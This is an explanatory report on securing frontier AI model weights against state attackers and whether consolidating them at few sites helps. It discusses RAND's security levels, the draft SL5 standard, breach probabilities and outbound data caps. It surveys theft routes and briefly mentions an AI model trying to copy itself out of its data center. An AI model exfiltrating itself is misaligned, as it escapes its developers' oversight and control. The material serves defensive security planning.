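# Does protecting AI model weights from state attackers require a few sites?

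## What are model weights, and what do the security levels mean?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. The largest language models have trillions of them, which together determine how the model answers a question. Anyone with a complete copy can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights of the most capable models are therefore a natural target for foreign intelligence services. Security specialists often argue that a developer can keep them from the best-equipped states only through consolidation, which means keeping the most sensitive models, and the work that needs their weights, at a few sites. Here, a site is one data center campus inside one physical perimeter. Consolidation conflicts with developers' commercial interest in training across several data centers and serving customers around the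 world.

### What a thief gains

A language model converts its input into numbers and passes them through a long series of large tables. The entries in those tables are the weights. Training begins with more or less arbitrary weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this repeats over an enormous body of text. Anyone who wants the finished weights must either go through that process or copy them.

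A model with 1.6 trillion weights of one byte each, called the example model here, occupies 1.6 terabytes and fits on a single two-terabyte drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, its 12.8 trillion bits take 12,800 seconds to transfer, or about three and a half hours. Running the model requires more equipment, because at least nine chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each have to work together just to hold the weights. A copy is any complete set of the weights, whether in storage or spread across the memory of a group of chips. A replica is a copy that a group of chips is using for training or for answering requests.

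*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organization RAND, argues for guarding this file above a developer's other assets. Reproducing a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) takes computing power, training data and engineering knowledge. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights skips all of this and needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of its tables. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The architecture is much harder to keep secret, and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. The dollar figures are for 2023 models, but the argument depends on the gap between the cost of making a model and the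 cost of running a stolen one.

Thiergart (2025) pointed out in a conference talk, *Security*, that whoever steals the weights can also remove the safety training the developer added before release, and that the developer then cannot control who uses the model or for what.

There are limits to what a thief gains from stolen weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND companion study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research knowledge. A thief can use the weights at once. A better training method helps the thief build one model after another, and in that respect some methods are worth more than any single model, though only to someone with the computing power and engineers to apply them. Stolen weights also lose value with time. The study cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed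 to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, a rival who starts from scratch two years after a theft needs about an eighth of the original computing power to match the stolen model.

The size of model weights helps defenders. RAND expects terabytes of data to be easier to monitor and protect from theft than a model's architecture, which an engineer can memorize.

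### Which activities need the weights

RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect a model. During training, the chips continually read and rewrite the weights, so they need full access to them throughout the run. Researchers then work on the trained model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower task). The developer's staff use it internally, and customers use it over the internet through an application programming interface (API). In some cases, another organization runs the model on its own premises, so a copy sits outside the developer's buildings.

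Answering requests with a trained model is called serving, or inference. The chips that produce the answer must have the weights loaded, but the customer can be far away and only needs to send and receive text. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the weights, so a developer can put a narrow, copy-resistant interface in front of them. More users therefore don't necessarily mean more people with access to the weights, although they may well mean more replicas. Customers of a public service also expect the model to be online at all times, which limits how far a developer can isolate it.

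Some copies of model weights have had much less protection than a data center offers. Thiergart said in May 2025 that developers still sometimes kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to do this less.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. Each class describes a single operation rather than a country or group, so the same state can mount a routine OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. Each class includes everything that the classes below it can do. RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as the protection needed to stop the corresponding class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint both scales, and the table condenses them.

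| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1 |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | SL3 |
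| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

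An OC5 operation has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. OC5 operations are also rarer. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a state's few highest-priority operations are OC5. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if its model is valuable enough to be one of those priorities.

The billion dollars covers only the specific operation, so it understates the attacker's resources, which also include tools and access the state already has. RAND also points out that a security team may estimate the cost of a break-in at half a million dollars, but a state that reuses tools it built years ago pays much less for each additional target.

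RAND lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, and not all of them involve hacking. They include exploiting software flaws unknown to the vendor (zero-days), tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up signals that leak from hardware, bribery, extortion, placing agents among job applicants, armed break-ins and military takeover. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond attackers up to OC3 but feasible for those at OC4 or OC5, so a company can have excellent defenses against criminals and none against some methods that states use. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

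Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND's benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that a capable attacker will get through some of them. SL5 also has strict requirements for buildings and networks, including complete network isolation for stored weights.

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The caution reflects the evidence behind the levels, which consists largely of interviews and workshops with some 30 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. These specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would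 stop every class of attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The levels are best read as calibrated expert judgment. A developer that implemented every SL5 measure would still have no test result showing that a top-priority state operation would fail.

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into requirements is a draft standard from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group founded in March 2025 that draws on AI developers, government specialists and data center operators. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes almost the same attacker as RAND, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. It widens the list of things to protect beyond the weights of designated models to include research and software that would help a rival build comparable models, inputs through which an attacker could corrupt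 a model, and outputs from which an attacker could imitate it. The draft also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the data center as a kind of insider threat, though this first version contains no measures specific to that threat.

The draft is aimed at an AI developer close to automating its own research. According to the draft, more of a model's value at that stage comes from internal work than from sales to the public. This matters for consolidation because a developer can confine a model it uses mainly in-house to a few sites much more easily than one that serves millions of customers.

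### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers distinguish three things that an attacker can damage. Confidentiality means that nobody obtains the weights without permission. Integrity means that nobody alters the weights, or the data and code that produce them, without the developer noticing. Availability means that the developer can use the model when it needs to. If a spy copies the example model's 1.6 terabytes, the developer loses confidentiality, but its own copy still works. If a saboteur slips poisoned data into the training run, the weights may stay secret while the model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. If a fire destroys the only copy, the weights can no longer be stolen, but the developer loses availability.

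RAND's 2024 levels cover only confidentiality. RAND acknowledged that integrity and availability are important but left them out of scope, and under its SL5 benchmark developers should even put security well ahead of availability. The draft SL5 standard lists all three as objectives. Thiergart gave a reason for the change in a 2025 talk. A rival state that has caught up no longer needs to steal anything, but it has more incentive to sabotage, because once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a developer that loses weeks or months to an attack may never regain its position. Thiergart acknowledged that how quickly a developer could recover is unknown, so the argument rests on a scenario. It still shows that a developer cannot judge consolidation only by its effect on theft. Keeping fewer copies gives a spy fewer places to look, but it also leaves the owner with fewer spares after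 an attack or an accident, and fewer clean versions to check a suspect one against.

### Where developers stand

In 2024 RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not consider off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and it expected that developers would need help from the national security community. A year later Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and that some were far behind. Thiergart had worked with the companies, but this was a personal estimate, and developers do not publish the information outsiders would need to check it.

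The outlook for SL5 has since improved for facilities that serve a trained model. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, finds that these can be built today with proven technologies. Such a facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. RAND also advises beginning detailed design and prototyping, which indicates that an operating facility is still far off. The SL5 Task Force is aiming for SL5 across frontier AI infrastructure in 2028 or 2029.

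### The public record of theft

Very few losses of weights are publicly known. RAND counted one certain and one arguable case in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. A leak can be a release by someone with legitimate access or theft by an outsider. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an international expert review, identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

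The closest later case involves Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a financially motivated criminal group broke in at the start of October 2026, and that intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider later that month. The second breach exposed datasets and other AI-related data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg, adds that the first group in some cases gained access to "partially created artificial intelligence models". No theft of a frontier model has been confirmed, and no public evidence points to a state. The second breach still shows that intruders can reach an AI company's machines through the supplier that hosts them.

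Much of what the press calls stealing AI models is distillation, in which a company puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, without accessing the weights. Three US agencies said in September 2026 that six China-based companies had extracted capabilities from American models this way, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that OpenAI found more than 15,000 users sending similar prompts designed to expose its models' hidden reasoning, and confirmed that Moonshot had not hacked its systems. RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, but the number of sites has little effect on it because the questions arrive through the same public service that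 paying customers use.

The lack of a confirmed theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them.

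## Why would fewer sites, copies and people make theft harder?

Too few thefts of weights are known for anyone to compare the records of developers that have few sites with those that have many, so the case for consolidation rests on reasoning. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, and each additional site gives the thief more people, suppliers, network links and equipment to exploit. Guards, shielding and expert defenders are scarce, and part of their cost recurs at every site, so a developer with a given budget should get more protection by keeping the weights in fewer places. Each of these claims is partly true, and the value of consolidation depends on how true each one is.

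### One copy is enough

All copies of a finished model are identical, so a thief who takes the example model's 1.6 terabytes from one building has the whole model. The developer therefore has to protect every copy.

The security team may have forgotten some of those copies. RAND mentions backups, researchers' working copies and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights saved during training. A researcher may make a copy for an afternoon's work and never delete it. Organizations in other fields have lost sensitive data through copies like these. Thieves stole a laptop holding records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Attackers got user data from Uber through backups in a less secure part of its systems. In 2017 a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street. It held details of security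 patrols and plans for protecting the Queen.

The number of copies is therefore a poor measure of risk. If a campus holds 200 replicas of the example model inside one isolated network, the same controls protect all of them, and deleting half would barely slow a thief who had got past those controls. A single backup on an office server could be more dangerous than all 200. Consolidation helps here mainly by making an inventory practical. If the developer permits weights in only a few places, a copy anywhere else is a clear violation that staff can search for.

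### What each site adds

Many of the vulnerabilities at a data center are not specific to AI. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them. They can also measure the hardware's electromagnetic or power emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys. Once they have access, they can send the weights out through the main network, the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, or a covert channel.

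Attackers can also get in through local contractors. In the breach of the US retailer Target, they first broke into a heating and cooling contractor, then used its access to Target's network to reach customer data. Even isolated networks need constant attention. One expert told RAND that on classified networks, which are supposed to be cut off from the internet, unintended communication occurred about 300 times a year. Each isolated network a developer adds is another that someone could connect to the outside by mistake.

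Only part of this exposure depends on the number of sites. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It points out that some openings for attackers, such as separate security systems, grow with the number of projects, while others, such as people and buildings, grow with total size. The same applies to data centers. Moving 300,000 chips from thirty campuses to three removes 27 perimeters, along with their external links and local contractors, but leaves the chips, the deliveries of spare parts and most of the technicians who replace failed equipment.

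### Scarce defenders

Few people have experience defending a company against a state's intelligence service. RAND's benchmark for SL4 requires a security team that has this experience and can find zero-days itself. SL5 adds heavier guarding, supervision of everyone who enters, and routine inspection of devices.

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that the US National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA lead quarterly attack exercises against strategically important AI systems. The attackers would use zero-days, physical intrusion, social engineering and insiders' credentials. If every site needed its own exercises, the agencies would have to lead 12 a year for three sites and 120 for thirty, alongside their other work. Nevo also expects full-scale SL5 facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

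Only some of this spending grows with the number of sites. A developer can audit its source code or verify a chip design once and use the result everywhere, and the cost of shielding and inspecting equipment depends mostly on the amount of equipment. Consolidation saves money on perimeters, guard shifts and sweeps for hidden devices, which recur at each site. For example, staffing one guard post around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time guards, since a week has 168 hours and each guard works 40. With ten posts per site, three sites need 126 guards and thirty need 1,260, assuming that larger sites need no more posts than small ones. Nevo gives only a rough total, without separating out the costs that recur at each site.

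Expert defenders may also be less scarce than the argument suggests. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project*, a forum thread about Forethought's note, one of its authors expected the US government to be able to provide SL4, and maybe SL5, to two to five projects. This was an informal guess about projects, each of which could have several sites, but it implies that expert defenders could cover more than one location.

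### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that each site has the same chance, p, of losing a complete copy to a thief in a given year, and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. A single site stays secure with probability 1 − p, and all n sites stay secure with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured the yearly chance that a site is breached, so this example assumes 2% for each site, independent of the others. With three sites, the chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. With thirty, it is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45.5%. Over five years, the chances rise to 26% and 95%. For thirty sites to be as safe as three, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.2%.

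The same arithmetic applies to repeated attacks on one building. RAND estimates what attackers can do in a single operation, and it notes that the overall chance of success is higher across many operations. If several states attack the same campus independently, n is the number of attempts, and closing other campuses does not reduce it.

By the same formula, consolidation does not reduce the risk of theft if all of that risk comes from the machines and staff inside the sites. Suppose a developer merges thirty sites into three, each ten times as large. Each large site then has the combined risk of ten small ones, 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, and the chance of a breach at one or more of the three is still 45.5%. Merging sites reduces the risk only to the extent that each separate site adds risk regardless of its size, or that the merged sites have better defenses.

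### Shared flaws

The formula assumes that breaches are independent, but one developer's data centers are likely to run much of the same software on similar hardware. A flaw in a shared component could let an attacker into all of them. RAND observes that states and other large organizations invest heavily in finding flaws in widely used products, then exploit those flaws in many operations. The WannaCry ransomware attack infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Firmware, the low-level software built into equipment, can also have flaws that affect many machines. In January 2024 researchers found a set of flaws called PixieFail in startup firmware that many manufacturers used, and each manufacturer had to supply its own fix.

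If a flaw like this is the thief's only way in, it opens either every site or none, so the risk stays at 2% however many sites there are. In practice, a developer would face both shared and local risks. If s is the yearly chance that a thief finds a way into every site, and q is the yearly chance of a breach at any one site by local means, such as a bribed technician, then the chance of at least one breach across n sites is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^n. In the table, the total risk for a single site is always 2%, and only the shared part of that risk varies.

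| Number of sites | All risk local | Three-quarters shared (s = 1.5%, q ≈ 0.5%) | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| 30 | 45.5% | 15.4% | 2.0% |

When three-quarters of the risk is shared between sites, a second site adds only half a percentage point to the chance of a breach. Going from three sites to thirty still makes a breach about five times as likely.

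Strong network isolation probably makes the number of sites matter more. If attackers cannot reach a site over the internet, a shared software flaw is not enough, and they also need a local route such as an insider or a tampered device. Better isolation therefore reduces the total risk, but a larger share of the remaining risk comes from these local routes. Tampered chips are an exception, since a supplier could deliver them to every site.

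Using different equipment at each site could make breaches less correlated, but it would help the thief, who needs only one exploitable flaw at one site. A commenter in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* made a similar argument about separate AI projects, saying that defenders with the same total resources can check one set of software libraries more easily than three somewhat different sets.

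### Spending per site and the weakest site

p also depends on what the developer spends. Suppose that the risk at a site is inversely proportional to its security budget, and that a developer can keep three sites at 2% a year each. If it spreads the same money over thirty sites, each gets a tenth as much and its risk rises to 20%. The chance of a breach at one or more sites is then 99.9% a year. To bring the combined risk of thirty sites down to that of the original three, the developer would have to spend ten times as much on each site as it did on the original three, or a hundred times as much in total. Nobody knows the true relation between spending and risk, but a fixed budget leaves less for each site as the number of sites grows.

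Differences between sites can matter more than their number. Thirty sites with a 0.1% risk of theft each have a combined risk of 3.0%, while three sites, two at 0.1% and one at 10%, have a combined risk of 10.2%. Eliminating the risk at the two safer sites would lower that figure only to 10%, whereas removing the weights from the third would lower it to 0.2%. A developer that wants to consolidate should therefore start by closing its riskiest sites.

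Sites could plausibly differ a lot in how vulnerable they are. IAPS expects limits on energy and permits to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. It also notes that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems, so a low p is hard to achieve anywhere.

### Weakest link and best shot

Economists have studied this structure in work on public goods, which benefit a whole group no matter who pays for them. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a correction to a 1983 paper, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what member i of a community contributes and X is the amount of the public good that everyone gets. The smallest contribution therefore sets the amount for everyone, whereas the largest sets it under the best-shot rule.

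Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies both rules to computer security and illustrates them with a city's defenses. If a single wall of uneven height surrounds the city, the city's safety depends on the wall's lowest point. If the city has several walls, its safety depends on the highest one.

Theft of weights follows the weakest-link rule, because a thief needs only one copy to have the whole model. Total loss follows the best-shot rule, because the developer still has the model if any copy survives. If each site has an independent probability p of being destroyed in a year, the chance of losing all n sites is p^n. When p is 2%, that chance is 2% with one site, 0.04% with two and 0.0008% with three. The second and third sites therefore provide most of the protection against total loss, while every added site increases the risk of theft. This favors a few sites over either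 one or many, at least before outages are considered.

The weakest-link rule also affects how much defenders choose to spend. Varian considers defenders who decide separately and have different costs. Effort beyond that of the least willing defender is wasted, so the defender with the highest costs sets the level for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include a defender with very high costs, so the system becomes less reliable as the group grows. If the defenders are identical, group size makes no difference. The problem could arise when a developer rents capacity from several cloud companies that each set their own security budget. The developer avoids it if it can impose one standard on every site, though somebody still has to pay for that standard everywhere.

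### The larger-target objection

Consolidation could also provoke a stronger attack, an objection Forethought raises to merging AI projects. A single project would have fewer systems to attack and more money for security, but a rival state would have more motive to steal from it and might attack harder and earlier, leaving less time to build defenses. Forethought concludes that the net effect is unclear. It expects a merger to help more against weaker thieves than against China, which has more skill than most attackers and stronger reasons to persist.

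A commenter in the *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project* thread illustrated the trade-off with figures they said were made up. In the example, an attacker has a 50% chance of success against a single project, but only 33% against each of three, because it has to divide its effort. Its chance of at least one success against the three is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%, so three projects are still less safe than one. The result depends on how much the attacker loses by dividing its effort. If its chance per project fell to about 21%, three projects would be as safe as one.

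Another commenter argued that the incentive to steal a model depends on what it can do, so the incentive should be the same for equally capable models whether there is one project or several. Forethought replied that the US government's decision to centralize would itself convince China that AI was decisive and lead it to try harder.

The objection is weaker for sites than for projects. When a developer moves a model from thirty sites to three, a thief who breaks into one site can steal no more than before, because each of the thirty already held a complete copy. Nor did the attacker have to divide its effort among the thirty sites, since it could concentrate on the weakest. A developer can also close sites without the kind of national decision that would alarm a rival government. However, a thief could steal more from one site if several developers moved their models into a shared facility.

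For the most valuable models, defenders have to plan for a full-strength attack however many sites they use, because SL5 is meant for attackers who already treat the model as a top priority. Varian's model of an attacker and a defender includes a maximum effort for each side. An attacker already at its maximum cannot try harder when consolidation makes the prize larger.

The reply does not cover models that are valuable but not yet among a state's few top priorities. A state that notices a new high-security campus might move such a model from its routine OC4 operations to its short list for OC5. Three SL4 sites might then protect the model less well than obscurity had.

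## Do RAND's levels and the draft SL5 standard limit the number of sites?

Neither RAND's 2024 benchmarks nor the network and facility rules of the draft SL5 standard set a maximum number of sites. RAND asks developers to control every copy of the weights and to limit what can leave the places that hold them. The draft standard confines each group of machines that handles the weights to one facility and forbids direct network links between these groups, but it allows a developer to build several groups. Some rules in both texts favor consolidation by making an additional site expensive or less useful.

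Neither RAND's levels nor the draft SL5 standard is binding. RAND describes its benchmarks as information for security teams, not as a standard or a compliance regime, and the SL5 Task Force calls its document a preliminary draft.

### Central control of copies

RAND's advice comes closest to consolidation at SL2, where it calls centralizing all copies of the weights on "a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems" critical because many other protections depend on it. This limits the number of systems, not sites, since one campus can contain dozens of systems and one storage system can extend over several campuses. At SL2, researchers may also have copies that the developer has not tracked, but the same security rules apply to those copies, and the developer must either prevent violations or search for them regularly. The weights must stay on servers, which rules out laptops.

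At SL3, RAND limits storage to "a small number of centrally managed locations" but doesn't give a number. Its examples are separate copies for training, research and production, so the locations differ by purpose and could all be in one building or in several. Researchers can no longer make their own copies. Each full copy needs the approval of several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and RAND suggests letting only 20 people make one. RAND mentions setting up a new data center as a reason for an authorized copy, so a developer at SL3 can add a site if the right people approve it and the new copy comes under the same controls.

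SL3 also restricts what authorized users can do with the weights, and RAND offers three ways to do this. Users can work through an interface that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns text. They can run any code on a server that caps its total output, or they can work freely in an isolated room that no electronic device may enter or leave. Many existing workflows, including those that use popular debugging software, give users full access to the weights and fit none of these arrangements.

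RAND's newer *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) describes SL3 in much more detail. It proposes 262 controls, adapted from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog for information systems, to address 31 highly feasible methods of attack by organized criminals and insiders. RAND designed the controls so that a developer could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. That is little time to build a data center, so a developer would presumably apply most of them at its existing sites.

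### What SL4 and SL5 add

The table summarizes the RAND requirements that most directly affect where weights can be and what can leave. Each column adds requirements to those in the column before it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Dedicated machines in a few centrally managed locations | Protected setups, physically separate from the outside world | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights |
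| Access | A checked interface, a server with capped output, or an isolated room | Special-purpose hardware that accepts only simple requests | In person on the isolated network, with outside links only for critical production uses |
| Suggested cap on outgoing data | 1% of the weights a year where users run their own code | 5% of the weights a year across all connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, by any means |
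| Entry | Two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every route | Guards and electronic systems on every route; no phones or laptops near the setup | Several armed guards; nobody works alone |
| Checks | Frequent sweeps for intruders, routine sweeps for hidden devices | Test software inside the setup keeps trying to reach the internet | Frequent inspections for drill holes, bugs and replaced cables |

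For SL4, RAND explicitly allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. A setup can be as small as one device or as large as a data center. If it is a whole data center, the developer's own offices count as outside it, and the cap applies to traffic between the two.

SL4 sets no maximum number of sites, but it restricts which sites qualify. The developer's hardware needs at least its own room, partly to make eavesdropping harder. RAND suspected in 2024 that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements, though a more specialized service might. A developer that rents capacity in many ordinary cloud data centers could therefore have to give up most of its sites to reach SL4.

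SL5 offers two ways to store weights. One is a completely isolated network, where RAND expects developers to train models and do research that needs direct access to the weights. Data rarely leaves this network, and only after several people review it. It must leave on media with at most a hundredth of the capacity needed for the weights. For the example model, the limit is 16 gigabytes, which excludes ordinary drives large enough to hold a full copy.

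For production, by contrast, RAND expects the public service, internal use and even deployments on customers' premises to run on a new kind of hardware security module (HSM). Existing HSMs are sealed devices that guard secret keys. The new version would hold the weights themselves, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning, but would have no function for outputting the weights. RAND notes that production would need many of these devices, so its strictest level allows many copies in many places, including other organizations' buildings.

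As far as RAND knew in 2024, no working example existed of the equipment this exception depended on. RAND also left open how the devices would exchange data and whether one could copy its weights to another. These are basic questions for a model as large as the example model, because its weights are split across chips that have to exchange data constantly to produce an answer.

RAND's 2026 design for secure inference data centers protects a whole facility instead. It divides the facility into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. Engineers give each component as few functions as possible and use mathematical proof to check the most critical components, including the protocols that govern how data passes between the parts. An outbound diode would let through pieces of the weights as well as answers, so the design also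 relies on these protocols and the separation. RAND lists no limit on the number of facilities among the design's operating constraints.

The specialists RAND consulted in 2024 disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would slow research or make collaboration harder. They agreed more on which measures to include than on which ones add the most protection. Their views therefore offer little basis for judging whether limiting the number of storage locations matters more or less than, say, capping outgoing data.

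### Networks, zones and enclaves in the draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues organize the draft standard around the SL5 Network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. Staff use it to develop, train and internally run the most sensitive models. The network can still cover several facilities joined by encrypted links, including data centers in different regions and an office in a city such as San Francisco. At each connection, traffic passes through at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one manufacturer's product does not expose the data.

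Every machine with network access to protected information has to be in a Red Zone, a hardened space built to the US government's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence. Areas with no network path to protected information are Black Zones, and one building can contain both.

The SL5 Network contains smaller isolated networks called Weight Enclaves. These hold the machines that need direct access to the weights for training, answering requests, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. Only software that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run there, and the draft bans interactive coding. Research experiments that an AI model writes and runs itself take place outside the enclave, on machines with limited privileges. So a researcher in a distant office can send requests to a model without any copy of the weights leaving its enclave.

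The draft SL5 standard requires each enclave to be in a single facility. A developer may set up several enclaves at different facilities but may not connect them directly over a network. Transfers that exceed the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, with safeguards along the way. To run the example model at five campuses, a developer would create five enclaves and send each one an encrypted drive. In this respect, a new site is easier to set up under the draft than under RAND's SL5 benchmark, which allows a full copy of the weights to leave the isolated network only inside a sealed device.

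The number of enclaves can also differ from the number of sites. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If it needs only a rack or a room, one campus could hold many enclaves.

### The outbound limit

The draft relies on the difference in size between a model and its answers. Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps how much data can leave per second, which Thiergart and colleagues intend as a last barrier if every other defense fails. Even an intruder who controls all the machines inside cannot send data out faster than the hardware allows. If the weights take up S bytes and the developer wants a theft to last at least T seconds, the cap is:

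r = S / T

With a cap of about 51 kilobytes per second, stealing the example model's 1.6 trillion bytes would take a year. A gigabit connection is almost 2,500 times as fast.

The draft asks each developer to set the figure based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and lists suitable thresholds among its open questions. RAND suggests figures, but warns that a thief may not need every byte. Storing the weights at four bits each would halve the example model to 0.8 terabytes, and such a copy can still perform well. Some models use only part of their weights for each piece of text, and a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from a fraction of such a model. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The table applies each cap to the full example model and to a tenth of it, or 160 gigabytes.

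| Cap | Average rate for the example model | Time to take 1.6 terabytes | Time to take 160 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year for a full copy | 51 kilobytes per second | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| RAND's SL3 example, 1% a year | 0.5 kilobytes per second | 100 years | 10 years |
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% a year | 2.5 kilobytes per second | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 figure, 50 gigabytes a month | 19 kilobytes per second | 2 years and 8 months | 3 months |

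With RAND's safety margin, the cap for a one-year theft falls from 51 to about 5 kilobytes per second.

RAND's figures work better as illustrations than as limits to adopt. For the example model, the SL5 figure allows more than seven times as much data out as the SL4 figure, and it is stricter only for models larger than 12 terabytes. This is partly because the SL5 figure also covers drives and paper documents. At SL3, RAND suggests that up to 50 researchers could each take out a gigabyte a month. Together they could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 37.5% of the example model, although RAND's suggested total for that arrangement is 1%. RAND calls for more research on where to set the SL4 threshold.

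A cap on each enclave gives less protection if a thief has access to several, because the thief can take a different part of the file from each and the caps add up. At 51 kilobytes per second each, three enclaves would yield the example model in four months and thirty would yield it in 12 days. To keep the time at a year, each of the thirty would need a cap of 1.7 kilobytes per second. The thief would have to get into all thirty, which is unlikely by local means such as bribery but plausible through a flaw that they share. RAND applies its SL4 cap to each protected setup, and the draft applies its limit at the boundary of each enclave. A developer with many enclaves therefore needs to add a limit for all of them together.

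The calculation is pessimistic in one respect. Data that leaves an enclave enters the SL5 Network, which is also cut off from the outside, so the thief still has to get the data out of that network.

A low cap also restricts legitimate work. At about four bytes per token, 51 kilobytes per second allows roughly 12,700 tokens per second, shared among everyone who uses the models in that enclave. To stay within the limit, Thiergart and colleagues suggest putting systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave, removing the intermediate reasoning that a model produces before its answer, or sending out only combined results. They also suggest having the protected model write a general plan for an experiment and leaving the details to less capable models outside. The approach depends on the weights being much larger than the output people need, and the draft calls for other controls where they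 are not.

The specialists RAND consulted disagreed about caps on outgoing data. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely hamper legitimate users. Nobody has published a trial at a frontier developer that would settle the question. The answer probably depends on how the model is used, because a group of researchers asking for short summaries needs far less outgoing data than thousands of AI agents writing code.

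### Rules that discourage additional sites

Thiergart and colleagues require every facility on the SL5 Network to meet the whole standard. An office where researchers only type questions to a model needs a Red Zone, as a data center does. This makes each location more expensive, including locations that hold no weights.

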